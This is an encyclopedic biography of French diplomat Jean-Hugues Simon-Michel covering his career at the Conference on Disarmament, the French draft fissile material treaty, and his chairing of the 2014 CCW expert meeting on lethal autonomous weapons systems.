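# Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel: French diplomat and disarmament ambassador in Geneva

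## Who is Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, and what career led him to Geneva?

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel is a French career diplomat who represented his country in disarmament talks in Geneva in the early to mid 2010s. He is known mainly for chairing the first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), held there over one week in May 2014. LAWS is the diplomatic name for weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action, though states had not agreed on a definition when the talks began. He later served as ambassador to Guatemala and then as ethics officer of the French foreign ministry, a post he still held in 2026.

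Two institutions in Geneva matter for his career, and outsiders often confuse them. The first, the Conference on Disarmament (CD), is the standing forum where 65 states negotiate arms control treaties. It dates from 1979, took its present name in 1984, and meets in three sessions a year at the Palais des Nations. It works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision, including what to discuss. Its members negotiated the treaty banning chemical weapons and most of the text of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

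The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty concluded in 1980. Its main text is short and general, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind. The states bound by it, called High Contracting Parties, meet every year in Geneva and can add a protocol on a weapon if they all agree that one is needed.

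The CD is a negotiating body with a fixed membership and no treaty of its own, and nuclear weapons dominate its agenda. The talks on autonomous weapons took place under the CCW, which is open to any state and does not cover nuclear weapons. France's ambassador to the CD also represents the country at CCW meetings, which is why a diplomat whose title mentions only the CD could chair a meeting of the CCW's parties.

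### Education and rank

He is usually said to have left the École nationale d'administration (ENA) in 1992, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak.

ENA was the graduate school that trained France's senior civil servants from 1945 until the government replaced it at the start of 2022. Candidates got in by competitive examination, spent about two years on placements and coursework, and left with a class ranking that set the order in which they chose from the jobs the state offered that year. Those at the top tended to choose the Conseil d'État, the finance inspectorate or the national audit court. The list also included places at the foreign ministry, and graduates who took one joined its senior staff without another examination. The other main way into the ministry was its own examination, the *concours d'Orient*, for candidates who knew languages such as Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

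The 1992 date comes from OpenSanctions, a database that banks and other companies use to screen the people they deal with. It lists Simon-Michel as a "politically exposed person", a label for holders of public office that implies no wrongdoing. The detailed view of the record lists Wikidata, which anyone can edit, as the source for his schooling and job titles, so finding the same date in both places doesn't confirm it. The only outside source attached to the record is a July 2012 article in the newspaper *La Croix*. A decree, a notice in the *Journal officiel* (the state's gazette) or an embassy biography would settle the matter, but none has been found.

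There are better reasons to distrust the rest of the entry. It omits his years in Geneva, the best-documented part of his career, jumping from 1998 to Guatemala in 2015. It also lists him as "Councillor of State" from 1992 and "First Councilor" from 1998.

The 1992 title almost certainly doesn't mean that Simon-Michel belonged to the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws and acts as France's highest administrative court, even though that is its literal meaning. ENA graduates who joined the Conseil d'État started as *auditeurs*, its most junior members, and took many years to become *conseillers d'État*. A member seconded to diplomacy would also normally keep the Conseil d'État title in official papers. But when the Ministère de l’Europe et des affaires étrangères made Simon-Michel acting ethics officer, its *Décision du 6 avril 2023 portant nomination du référent déontologue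 par intérim* described him as *conseiller des affaires étrangères hors classe*.

That is a diplomatic rank, roughly "senior counsellor for foreign affairs". The database title, "Councillor of State", is most likely a mistranslation of *conseiller des affaires étrangères*. CFDT-MAE's *Projet Guide du parcours* (2017), a draft career guide on the website of a staff union at the ministry, explains where the rank stood. The corps of *conseillers* had two grades, an ordinary one with eleven pay steps and, above it, the *hors classe* with four. The *ministres plénipotentiaires* were a separate corps with three grades, whose members could expect to head embassies.

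Simon-Michel still held the rank of *conseiller* in April 2023, after serving as ambassador in Geneva and in Guatemala. In the French diplomatic service, the title of ambassador normally comes with the post rather than with a diplomat's personal rank, so a *conseiller* can run a mission without first becoming a *ministre plénipotentiaire*.

"First Councilor" is harder to interpret. In a French embassy, the *premier conseiller* is a senior diplomat, often the ambassador's second in command. If the entry means this, Simon-Michel went abroad in 1998, six years after leaving school, but the entry names no embassy. *Premier conseiller* is also a grade of judge in the ordinary administrative courts, which also recruited from ENA. The title could equally be a garbled reference to a promotion within the ministry, so it is not enough to establish that he was posted abroad.

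The name of his rank has since changed, which readers comparing the ministry's papers could mistake for a change of career. The Ministère de l’Europe et des affaires étrangères called him *administrateur de l'État* ("state administrator") when it gave him the ethics post in his own right from September 2023. It added "of the second grade" when it renewed him in its *Décision du 1er juillet 2026 portant nomination du référent déontologue*.

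The cause is almost certainly a reform of the whole senior civil service. The government abolished ENA and began replacing the old elite corps with a single body of state administrators. According to a Sénat report, diplomats believed for a time that they would escape the reform, until their minister gave up on an exemption and tried to fit the ministry into it instead. An information report from the Assemblée nationale describes the ministry's two senior corps as being in *mise en extinction*, meaning that they take no new members and disappear as the existing ones leave or transfer.

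### Deputy director for strategic affairs, 2008

The earliest firm date in Simon-Michel's career is 25 February 2008. The French foreign ministry's organisation chart, updated that day, lists him as deputy to Philippe Carré, the director of strategic affairs, security and disarmament. Bernard Kouchner was foreign minister at the time.

The directorate had four units, each under its own head:

| Unit | Head in February 2008 |
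|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation | Martin Briens |
| Multilateral questions and disarmament | Camille Grand |
| Strategic affairs | Nicolas Niemtchinow |
| Security | Daniel Ratier |

English versions of these titles can mislead. In its English chart dated January 2008, the Ministère des Affaires étrangères et européennes gives the title "Deputy Director" to the heads of units, who are *sous-directeurs* in the French chart. Briens, for instance, becomes "Deputy Director for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation". Simon-Michel was the *adjoint*, ranking directly below Carré, so his job covered the whole directorate rather than a single unit. The English chart omits every director's *adjoint*, so his absence from it doesn't indicate when he took up the post.

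The ministry placed multilateral disarmament beside strategy and security rather than in its separate directorate for the United Nations and international organisations, headed by Sylvie-Agnès Bermann. This makes sense for a state with nuclear weapons, since a position France takes in a disarmament forum may bind its own forces. Military cooperation with other countries and the European Union's common foreign policy also had their own heads elsewhere on the organisation chart.

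This was close to ideal preparation for Geneva. An ambassador at a negotiating forum speaks on instructions from the capital, and Carré's directorate had the expertise behind those instructions on disarmament. The CD's main unfinished work was nuclear, above all a proposed treaty to stop the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads), which fell within the field of Briens's unit. Judging by its title, Grand's unit would have handled the CCW and other agreements on conventional arms. As deputy to the director, Simon-Michel would have dealt with both areas.

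In March 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy gave a speech in Cherbourg that set out France's nuclear policy and called for negotiations on the fissile material treaty to open without delay. In May more than a hundred states met in Dublin and adopted a ban on cluster munitions, which France joined. They had negotiated it outside the CCW, whose parties had failed to agree on one. The directorate dealt with both matters while Simon-Michel was there or shortly after, but the chart lists only names and titles, so it doesn't show what part he had in either, or whether he was still in the post by May.

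At least one colleague had already moved from the directorate to Geneva, though to a much more junior post than ambassador. Thomas Wagner, a French diplomat who later worked for the European Union, served in the strategic affairs, security and disarmament directorate from 1996 to 1999 and then as a first secretary at France's mission to the CD until 2002, according to IUCN Leaders Forum's short biography, *Thomas Wagner*. His case alone doesn't show that such moves were common.

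### The undocumented years

Two stretches of his career before Geneva are undocumented, the longer one from 1992 to February 2008. A diplomat of his seniority would ordinarily have spent part of those sixteen years in embassies or missions abroad, but any such postings are unknown. The date he became Carré's deputy is also unknown.

The shorter gap begins after February 2008. He may have stayed in the directorate for some time, or held another post before Geneva. The headline of a July 2012 *La Croix* article describes him as the head of "the French delegation", without naming the conference. In early 2013, Élisabeth Guigou opened a round table at the Assemblée nationale on the planned arms trade treaty and introduced him as ambassador and France's representative to the Conference on Disarmament. The gap therefore covers four years or so at most. The ministry's diplomatic yearbooks and the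 United Nations' delegation lists for its disarmament meetings are the most likely places to find what he did in those years.

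## What did he do as France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament?

Simon-Michel represented France at the CD for about three and a half years, from early 2012 to July 2015. Members welcomed him as the new French ambassador on 7 February 2012, according to *Pause, play, or rewind* (Irsten, 2012), a report for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The decree appointing him was not found, so he may have started some weeks earlier. His predecessor was most likely Éric Danon, who held the post around 2010, but no record of the handover was found. Alice Guitton succeeded him and stayed until 2018, according to the French Ministry of Defence's *Biographie de Madame Alice Guitton*.

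The United Nations' *List of participants* (2014) for a CCW meeting that November names Simon-Michel as head of the French delegation. The other members were four colleagues from his mission, including a naval captain who served as military adviser, and three officials from Paris, one each from the foreign ministry, the armed forces' general staff and the defence ministry's legal department. The list gives his correct title, permanent representative to the CD. UN press summaries from 2012 call him France's permanent representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva, which is a different post.

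Simon-Michel's job also covered other treaties. At the December 2013 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, he gave introductory remarks at a side event alongside a German and a Danish speaker (Guthrie, 2013).

### The deadlock

The CD had negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Before its members can negotiate, they must adopt a programme of work by consensus. The programme lists the subjects for the year and sets up a body to handle each. It lapses at the end of the year, and members must then agree on a new one. Meier (2013), in *Abrüstungskonferenz*, counted 2012 as the sixteenth year in a row without new negotiations and likened the routine to the film *Groundhog Day*.

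The quarrel was mostly about the proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons, known as the fissile material cut-off treaty. In June 2012 Germany's ambassador complained that a single member had blocked the opening of talks for three years, and told the others to stop using that as an excuse, according to UN Geneva's *France Assumes Presidency of the Conference on Disarmament* (2012). He didn't name the member, but it was Pakistan. At the same meeting, Pakistan's delegate argued that a treaty covering only future production would discriminate against states with smaller stocks. Pakistan worried that such a treaty would preserve any lead India had in material already made.

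Countries other than Pakistan also posed difficulties. Cuba's delegate had complained in February that the treaty was holding up the rest of the agenda, and many non-aligned states wanted talks on abolishing nuclear weapons.

Simon-Michel arrived during a debate about whether to suspend the CD. Ecuador, which held the presidency, had suggested putting it on standby or meeting only briefly if members could not agree. Mexico and the Netherlands were willing to consider this. Sweden's ambassador warned that governments would then gradually withdraw their disarmament staff from Geneva. Irsten reported that Simon-Michel, in his first statement, maintained that the CD could still do its job and promised to work to revive it when his turn as president came.

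This was probably France's position rather than a newcomer's optimism. In October 2015, after he had left, France's representative still called the CD irreplaceable and listed the consensus rule among its strengths (United Nations, 2015). As a state with nuclear weapons, France has an obvious interest in a forum where nobody can outvote it.

### President of the CD, summer 2012

The CD presidency rotates among members every four working weeks, in English alphabetical order, and reached France on 26 June 2012. *CD continues to fail to make progress* (Fihn, 2012) names Simon-Michel as the incoming president that day. His term was awkward because the CD went into recess straight after his first meeting and did not return until 31 July. Germany took over on 21 August.

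His aims were modest. Members had already considered two draft programmes of work that year without adopting either, and an Egyptian attempt had failed in March. He told them the situation was becoming unacceptable to many states, and that he would consult the regional groups on whether the political will for a programme had appeared since then. Algeria's delegate hoped having a nuclear-armed state in the chair might help.

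The Conference did not agree on a programme of work during his presidency. At his last meeting as president, he regretted the lack of consensus and thanked delegations for their lively debates, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses New Types of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2012). Neither UN account mentions a draft programme of his own. No other president that year did better, so the failure is weak evidence about his skill.

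At that last meeting he also kept his roles as president and as France's ambassador separate. As president he read out a history of three neglected agenda items, prepared by the UN's disarmament research institute. When Algeria's delegate asked whose document it was and whether it would go into the annual report, he answered that he had read it on the presidency's sole responsibility. Reaching Critical Will's *The CD discusses three remaining agenda items* notes that he then spoke "in his national capacity" when he argued that nuclear disarmament could not be separated from other kinds.

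### The Arms Trade Treaty

During the CD's July recess, states met at the UN in New York to negotiate an Arms Trade Treaty. Simon-Michel very likely led the French team, since this conference best fits the July 2012 *La Croix* headline.

The talks ended without agreement. Back in Geneva in August, he expressed France's regret at the outcome and promised that France would keep working with its partners for a treaty. He pointed out that small arms cause most of the world's deaths from weapons, and that existing controls on conventional arms were at best regional. His remarks are less clear about which clauses France wanted in the text. Algeria's delegate complained specifically that the July draft left out the right of peoples to self-determination, to which many countries in the CD owed their existence as states.

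A second conference failed in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority, and the Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The treaty requires governments to control exports of eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to small arms, as well as their ammunition and parts. A government may not approve a transfer if it knows that the weapons would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse the export if that risk is overriding.

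Simon-Michel discussed the treaty on television with the journalist Matthieu Mabin. The notice in Theatrum Belli's *Entretien avec Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, ambassadeur de France* calls the treaty the first major text against the illicit trade in conventional arms, but it quotes none of his answers, so it doesn't show what he thought of the result.

The treaty's supporters had succeeded by abandoning consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *Wrapping up the Ecuadorian presidency* had already noted in early 2012 that most delegations in the arms trade talks feared a veto by one or two states at the end. France voted for the treaty but continued to defend the consensus rule at the CD, where the subject was nuclear weapons.

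### The French draft treaty on fissile material

*Another round of thematic debates* (Fihn) lists France among the states that were already calling the cut-off treaty the CD's priority in May 2012. France's main initiative came near the end of Simon-Michel's term. On 19 February 2015, the day President François Hollande gave a speech on nuclear deterrence at the Istres air base, France announced that it would submit a draft treaty. The delegation repeated the promise at the CD a week later (Gandenberger, *CD members re-share views on a fissile material cut-off treaty*, 2015). It formally deposited the text on 9 April, according to *France submitted draft fissile material cutoff treaty to the Conference on Disarmament* (2015), a notice from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

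The draft was state policy, and France (2015) presented it in an official paper as proof of its commitment to early negotiations. The drafters borrowed wording where they could from the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests, which states had already accepted.

Simon-Michel argued for the draft that month in an interview with *Désarmement et non-prolifération nucléaire*, a newsletter for French parliamentarians. Its editors, Collin and Bouveret, both belonged to groups campaigning against nuclear weapons. They asked how the draft could be credible when it left out the material that states had already produced.

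He answered that the test ban had limited how far states could improve their weapons, and that the new treaty would limit how many they could make. Everyone could see, he added, that you turn off the tap before you empty the swimming pool. He thought that going further on military stocks would end any prospect of opening talks. The draft contained one rule on stocks, which he called the "one-way" principle: any military material a state chose to give up would pass permanently to civilian use, under verification.

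Many CD members rejected this approach. Egypt, Algeria, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan had insisted in June 2012 that a treaty must deal with stocks. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, objected most pointedly that a ban on future production could freeze the inequality between states that held such material and states that did not. Japan took a position in between. It was prepared to ban states from passing stocks to other countries, or from returning material to weapons use after declaring it surplus. The French one-way rule resembles the second of these bans.

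The Shannon mandate of 1995, a procedural compromise named after the Canadian diplomat who brokered it, would let negotiations begin on a production ban while leaving members free to raise the issue of stocks once talks were under way. Britain and Canada thought this was enough, but Pakistan did not.

Simon-Michel's appeal to realism was only half convincing. Pakistan was blocking the talks because it wanted stocks covered, so a draft that left them out was unlikely to win its support. But a draft that included them would probably have lost the support of several nuclear-armed states, including France. France also had little to lose from its own text, since it had already stopped production and was dismantling its plants. In *Statement by Amb. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel*, Simon-Michel (2015) put the cost of the dismantling at more than 8 billion euros. The main new burdens on France would have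 been inspections and a permanent legal ban on resuming production.

He was encouraged by a group of government experts, set up by the General Assembly, that had agreed on a report about the treaty on 2 April 2015. He told other governments that talks had never gone so far into the substance and that the differences now seemed surmountable to everyone. This was too hopeful, because Pakistan had refused to join the group.

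On 7 July 2015, the day Simon-Michel took leave of the CD, the acting head of the UN's disarmament office, Kim Won-soo, was still appealing to members for flexibility, according to UNRCPD's *Acting High Representative for Disarmament Affairs addresses Conference on Disarmament* (2015). In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma*, India's ambassador, Varma (2015), praised Simon-Michel's "profound knowledge of issues" and "wise counsel", though diplomats are nearly always generous at farewells. Varma also backed a cut-off treaty on condition that it met India's national security interests. The Conference on Disarmament (2015) reported to the General Assembly that it had ended the year without a programme of work. Members had agreed only to informal discussions, which they defined as "neither pre-negotiations nor negotiations".

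### Step-by-step disarmament

The cut-off treaty was one part of a wider French argument about how nuclear disarmament should proceed. Simon-Michel made this argument most fully on 1 May 2015 in New York, where he headed the French delegation at the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT allows five states, including France, to have nuclear weapons for the time being. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on general and complete disarmament.

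France reads those two undertakings together. In its view, nuclear disarmament depends on the wider security situation and must come through a series of practical steps. The next steps would be the test ban's entry into force and the cut-off treaty. Simon-Michel had made the Article VI argument at the CD in August 2012, and Algeria's delegate immediately replied that nuclear disarmament was a priority and should not have to wait for progress elsewhere.

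To show that the steps were real, he said that France had closed and dismantled its test site, scrapped its land-based missiles, and cut its submarine and air forces by a third. Hollande had just published what Simon-Michel called unprecedented figures: 54 air-launched missiles and three sets of 16 submarine missiles. Two weeks before, Simon-Michel had taken foreign delegates around a former nuclear weapons store at the Luxeuil air base.

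Collin and Bouveret disputed much of this record. They pointed out that the number of submarine missiles already appeared in parliamentary reports every year. No outside body had verified the dismantling of French missiles and warheads, which is a serious objection to calling the cuts irreversible. Their claim that the arsenal had grown was less persuasive, because it relied on comparing two round figures: Hollande's 300 warheads and the "fewer than 300" given by his predecessor, Nicolas Sarkozy.

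Their larger complaint was that France was still modernising its forces, with new submarines and a new missile in preparation. When the French delegation told the CD in February 2015 that it would work tirelessly for disarmament, Reaching Critical Will's *Truth or wisdom* replied that France was "certainly not actively pursuing it". The two sides were partly arguing about different things. France had a smaller arsenal than in the early 1990s, but it was also paying to keep that arsenal for decades.

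Simon-Michel's own opinion is hard to find in any of this. He may have chosen the examples, but the policy was not his. Even in the interview, where he might have spoken more freely, he used the swimming pool, the reading of Article VI and the line that disarmament cannot be decreed and has to be built, all of which appeared again in the official statement a few weeks later. His words on security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, restated a 1995 French declaration that France had cited in its official report the year before.

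### The humanitarian campaign

While he was in Geneva, a growing number of governments and campaigners argued that the effects of any nuclear explosion were so terrible that states should ban the weapons. Sixteen countries, including Egypt, made a joint statement on those effects in Vienna in spring 2012. Three intergovernmental conferences followed, in Norway in 2013 and in Mexico and Austria in 2014. France attended none of them, and according to Collin and Bouveret it dismissed the first, which drew 126 states, as a "distraction".

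In May 2015, Simon-Michel replied that France fully understood the consequences and for that reason ruled out using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He said France kept them only to deter attacks on its vital interests, in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and insisted that this complied with international law. In response to the campaigners' fear of accidents, he told the meeting that delegates who had toured Luxeuil would have seen for themselves that there was no risk of unintended use.

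Neither point really answered the objection. The campaigners were concerned with what happens after a nuclear explosion, and a defensive purpose does not reduce the damage. A tour of an empty store could show how France used to guard its weapons, but it could not rule out an accident with the ones still in service.

His argument against the proposed ban itself was stronger. He told the newsletter that its supporters wanted to outlaw deterrence without considering why states relied on it, and that disarmament had to involve the states that held the weapons. A treaty without those states would not remove any warheads. Supporters expected the ban to work more slowly, by creating a new norm that would reinforce Article VI.

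Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons got their treaty in July 2017, two years after Simon-Michel left Geneva, at a UN conference that could decide by vote. France stayed away from the talks and has refused to join the treaty.

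## How did he come to chair the first UN talks on autonomous weapons, and what did he do as chair?

Simon-Michel chaired the first talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) because he was already chairing the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) when its parties agreed to hold them. He had also proposed the talks.

### The mandate of November 2013

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before any were in use, and in April 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments first debated the matter on 30 May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council, after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, sent the Council a report recommending a moratorium. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, lists France among the states that wanted the CCW to take up the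 question. Her account is detailed, but Mary Wareham coordinated the campaign and so had a stake in the subject.

The choice of forum mattered because the Human Rights Council can decide by vote, while any party to the CCW can block a decision. Military officers and arms control diplomats also have more influence in the CCW. Brazil and Austria accepted the CCW as a suitable place for the talks but insisted that other UN bodies should stay free to act.

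Simon-Michel was most likely in line to chair the CCW's 2013 annual meeting before autonomous weapons were on its agenda. The *Provisional Agenda* (2013), which an unnamed "Chairperson-designate" submitted in June, has items on mines, compliance and membership but none on autonomous weapons. The parties confirm the chair's nomination when the meeting opens, normally as a formality. The job tends to rotate among regional groups, and France held it in 2013 and Poland in 2014, so his selection probably had more to do with the rotation than with autonomous weapons.

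In October 2013 he told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "an appropriate disarmament forum" should discuss lethal autonomous robots. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) reports that he proposed a draft mandate on 11 November, during informal consultations before the annual meeting. A mandate is the decision that sets what a meeting may discuss and who is responsible for it. He asked for a three-day Meeting of Experts, an informal CCW meeting that discusses a subject and reports on it but cannot negotiate rules.

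The main argument was about the word "emerging" in the draft's phrase "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, and Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested covering "existing" technologies as well. Neither change was adopted, but India secured a phrase tying the talks to the CCW's objectives and purposes, and the meeting was extended from three days to four.

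Simon-Michel chaired the parties' meeting on 14 and 15 November, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, confirms. On the second day, the parties adopted the mandate by consensus in their final report. The mandate instructed "the Chairperson" to convene the experts from 13 to 16 May 2014 and then report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility", "objectively reflecting the discussions held".

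The final report gives no reason for handing the task to the chairperson. One advantage was that participants would not have to approve his report, as Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* explained, so nobody could hold up the talks by disputing a sentence in it. The arrangement also left the job with the person who had proposed it, even though Poland's ambassador, Remigiusz Henczel, was due to chair the next annual meeting.

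JURIST's *UN concludes first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014) describes the plan as France's initiative. Simon-Michel's roles as ambassador and chair are hard to separate at this stage, since he was promoting a French idea and, as chair, could also draft the text. In an e-mail to Arms Control Today ten days after the decision, he called the May meeting "a first step" towards a common understanding of the questions and said it was too early to predict the result.

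### Four days in May 2014

UN officials counted 87 participating states, a record for a meeting of this kind. Wareham's breakdown of 74 parties and signatories and 12 observers adds up to 86. The campaign sent 40 people. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, urged delegates to take "pre-emptive action", which went well beyond what the mandate required.

The mandate set the dates, the subject and the duty to report but left the sessions, speakers and format open, so Simon-Michel and his team designed most of the meeting. The agenda that the CCW (2014) issued beforehand divided the subject into four themes and listed questions for each. Outside experts opened every thematic session with short talks, and delegations then responded.

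Four "friends of the chair", diplomats from other countries, each ran a session on Simon-Michel's behalf. He chaired the military session, the general debate and the closing sessions himself.

| Session | In the chair | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Michael Biontino, Germany | Raja Chatila, Paul Scharre, Ronald Arkin, Noel Sharkey, Jean-Paul Laumond, Hajime Wakuda, Youngwoon Park |
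| Ethics and sociology | Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, Brazil | Dominique Lambert, Peter Asaro |
| Law of war | Aya Thiam Diallo, Mali | Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman, Marco Sassòli |
| Other international law | Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone | Thilo Marauhn, Christof Heyns, Nils Melzer |
| Operational and military | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | Mark Hagerott, Heigo Sato, Olivier Madiot, Wolfgang Richter |

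Simon-Michel presumably chose the friends of the chair as well. Three of the four came from Africa and Latin America, which gave countries unlikely to build autonomous weapons a visible part in the talks. Mali had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

In the technical session, Chatila, a French roboticist, divided autonomy into collecting data through sensors, interpreting it, deciding and acting. A machine can do each of these more or less well, so he called autonomy a "relative notion". Scharre, an American defence analyst, warned delegates not to treat machines as if they were people. The US delegation similarly said that weapons match what they detect against criteria that humans set and do not make decisions.

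The first afternoon ended with a debate between two roboticists who had been arguing for years. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that soldiers commit crimes and that well-designed machines might behave better and save civilian lives. He thought a ban was premature, but he said nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with the law of war. He supported a moratorium while states agreed on definitions and established whether the benefits were real.

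Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a member of the campaign. He replied that after decades of research there was still no reliable way for a machine to tell soldiers from civilians. The law also requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Sharkey argued that no formula could replace an experienced commander's judgement in doing so. He also warned that the weapons would spread widely and that nobody could predict how rival machines would interact. He proposed five levels of human supervision over targeting, which shifted the focus from the machine's intelligence to the degree of human control.

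Arkin supported a moratorium, so he and Sharkey disagreed less than the format suggested. Neither wanted armies to use these weapons in 2014. They disagreed about whether to keep the option open, and Sharkey had the stronger argument, because proliferation would still be dangerous even if the technology improved as Arkin hoped. But Sharkey's doubts about what machines could do were also partly a forecast. The next day Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, said one could assume that computers would eventually learn to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

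Delegates sat in silence for a while after the two finished. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate, then asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. China's delegate, speaking personally, was troubled by the effort to design even more lethal ways of killing.

Speakers at the military session were more sceptical than one might expect. Madiot, a lieutenant colonel presenting the view of the French joint staff, said no one was planning to deploy autonomous weapons. He doubted their value where an army needs to win civilians' support. Hagerott, of the US Naval Academy, expected short-term benefits but a gradual loss of human control, and suggested limits on the number of machines and on very small ones. In his summary, Simon-Michel mentioned that the weapons might reduce civilian harm, but gave more space to operational risks and the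 fear that they would upset the balance between states.

By the end of the week Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had called for a ban. No state argued strongly for the weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of possible advantages. In his closing remarks Simon-Michel recalled that the CCW had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they were operational. Campaigners used the same precedent to argue for a ban, but he used it only to show that the subject belonged in the CCW.

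### The chair's report

Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his report on the last afternoon. He didn't need the delegates' approval, but showing them the text first made later complaints less likely. They asked for few changes. He corrected the title, which had left out the word "informal", and added four countries to the list of participants. The final version, dated 11 June 2014 and numbered CCW/MSP/2014/3, is four pages long.

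Simon-Michel recorded that participants agreed the discussion was at a preliminary stage and that they needed to assess current and future robotics, according to Boulanin and Grip in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Most delegations thought they now understood the subject better, but most also thought it too soon to agree on a definition or to say where the talks should lead. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* quotes him on their future: "Many delegations expressed the view that the process should be continued."

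Much more remained in dispute. Some delegations wanted to measure autonomy by objective criteria, such as how well a system perceives its surroundings. Critics objected on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine, while others replied that the commander or operator would still decide whether to use force. States also disagreed on whether anyone could be held responsible for an unlawful attack and whether the weapons would make wars easier to start. Simon-Michel listed four options for the next step without ranking them: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and a ban.

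In the technical part of the report, he mentioned meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep real control over each attack. The British disarmament group Article 36 had promoted it in briefing papers for delegates, and campaigners made it a central message in May. According to Wareham's summary, Simon-Michel wrote that many speakers had stressed that the idea could be useful for addressing autonomy, while others had said it needed further study in the CCW.

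The chair's report doesn't support campaigners' claims of an "emerging consensus" around the concept. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) presents the report as reflecting such a consensus, and Wareham used the same phrase. But saying that a concept "could be useful" does not amount to accepting a rule, and "many interventions" need not mean most states. Reaching Critical Will also mentioned, in the sentence after its claim of consensus, that others wanted further study.

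The closing statements also support this. The United States said the formula didn't capture the full range of human activity in developing and using weapons, and preferred its own policy of "appropriate" human judgement. India called human control a "vague concept". Pakistan also found the idea vague and would not accept it as a substitute for a ban, according to Wareham's notes, although she wrote that only the United States and India seemed hesitant. Canada and the Netherlands wanted to discuss it further.

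A weaker idea had broad support. Biontino, reporting on the technical session, found a "widespread understanding" that humans should always keep some sort of control, but no clear view of what it should look like. Almost any government could accept that, even one that thought a commander's decision to launch the weapon was enough control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the reception more accurately. Many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, and others thought the concept needed more work. By November even Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) acknowledged that states were using several different terms, and asked them to explain what they meant.

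### Was he neutral?

France also took part in the May meeting as a state while its ambassador chaired it. It considered writing a definition "premature", though it offered elements of one. In the French view, autonomy meant that a system had no human supervision, behaved unpredictably and could adapt to a changing environment. These criteria excluded existing automated weapons and remotely controlled drones. France also said that humans should remain the only ones to decide on the use of lethal force, but that it was too early to take a final position on the weapons.

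Boulanin and Grip list France's technical statement of 13 May under Simon-Michel's name. If he delivered it in person, he was not chairing at the time, because Germany was running that session. He had similarly kept his role as president of the Conference on Disarmament separate from his role as France's representative.

Simon-Michel reported that most delegations thought a definition premature, which was also the French position. That alone is not evidence of bias, because the United States and Russia were also reluctant to define the weapons so early. Germany hoped for a more substantive definition. Austria's position is less clear, since Boulanin and Grip say it sided with Germany, while Wareham says it called the search for common definitions premature. Simon-Michel also listed a moratorium among the options, although France opposed one.

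One phrase in the report does lean towards the French position. Austria had asked states to freeze the development and testing of these weapons. France objected that a moratorium would hamper civilian research, because the same technologies have civilian uses. The report described the option as a moratorium on "research", which sounds broader than Austria's proposal and easier to reject. The wording may simply be the result of summarising four days of talks in four pages, and no delegation seems to have complained.

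French influence is easier to see in the mandate. Simon-Michel's draft limited the talks to emerging technologies, which formally excluded weapons already in service, as France and several other military powers preferred. But Israel and the United States had rejected Cuba's attempt to change the wording, so a chair with no national interest at stake would probably have ended up with the same text.

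### Complaints about the speakers

None of the invited experts was a woman. Norway and Williams both raised this in the general debate. Moyes (2014), in *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking*, counted 17 experts in 18 speaking slots, which matches the agenda before Park's late addition. According to Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC’s world leading female experts*, the organisers explained that CCW states had forwarded names but proposed no suitable women.

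Moyes called the idea that no suitable women existed "preposterous", and Sharkey published a list of six from ICRAC's own circle. One of them, Heather Roff, had spoken from the floor that week. The organisers' answer was a poor excuse, though it did spread the blame, and Sharkey noted that Norway had not put forward any women either. The organisers had several months to ask for more names, and the campaign had been in regular contact with Simon-Michel's team since December. Article 36 responded by starting a list of men who pledged not to speak on all-male panels about disarmament. No reply from Simon-Michel himself was found.

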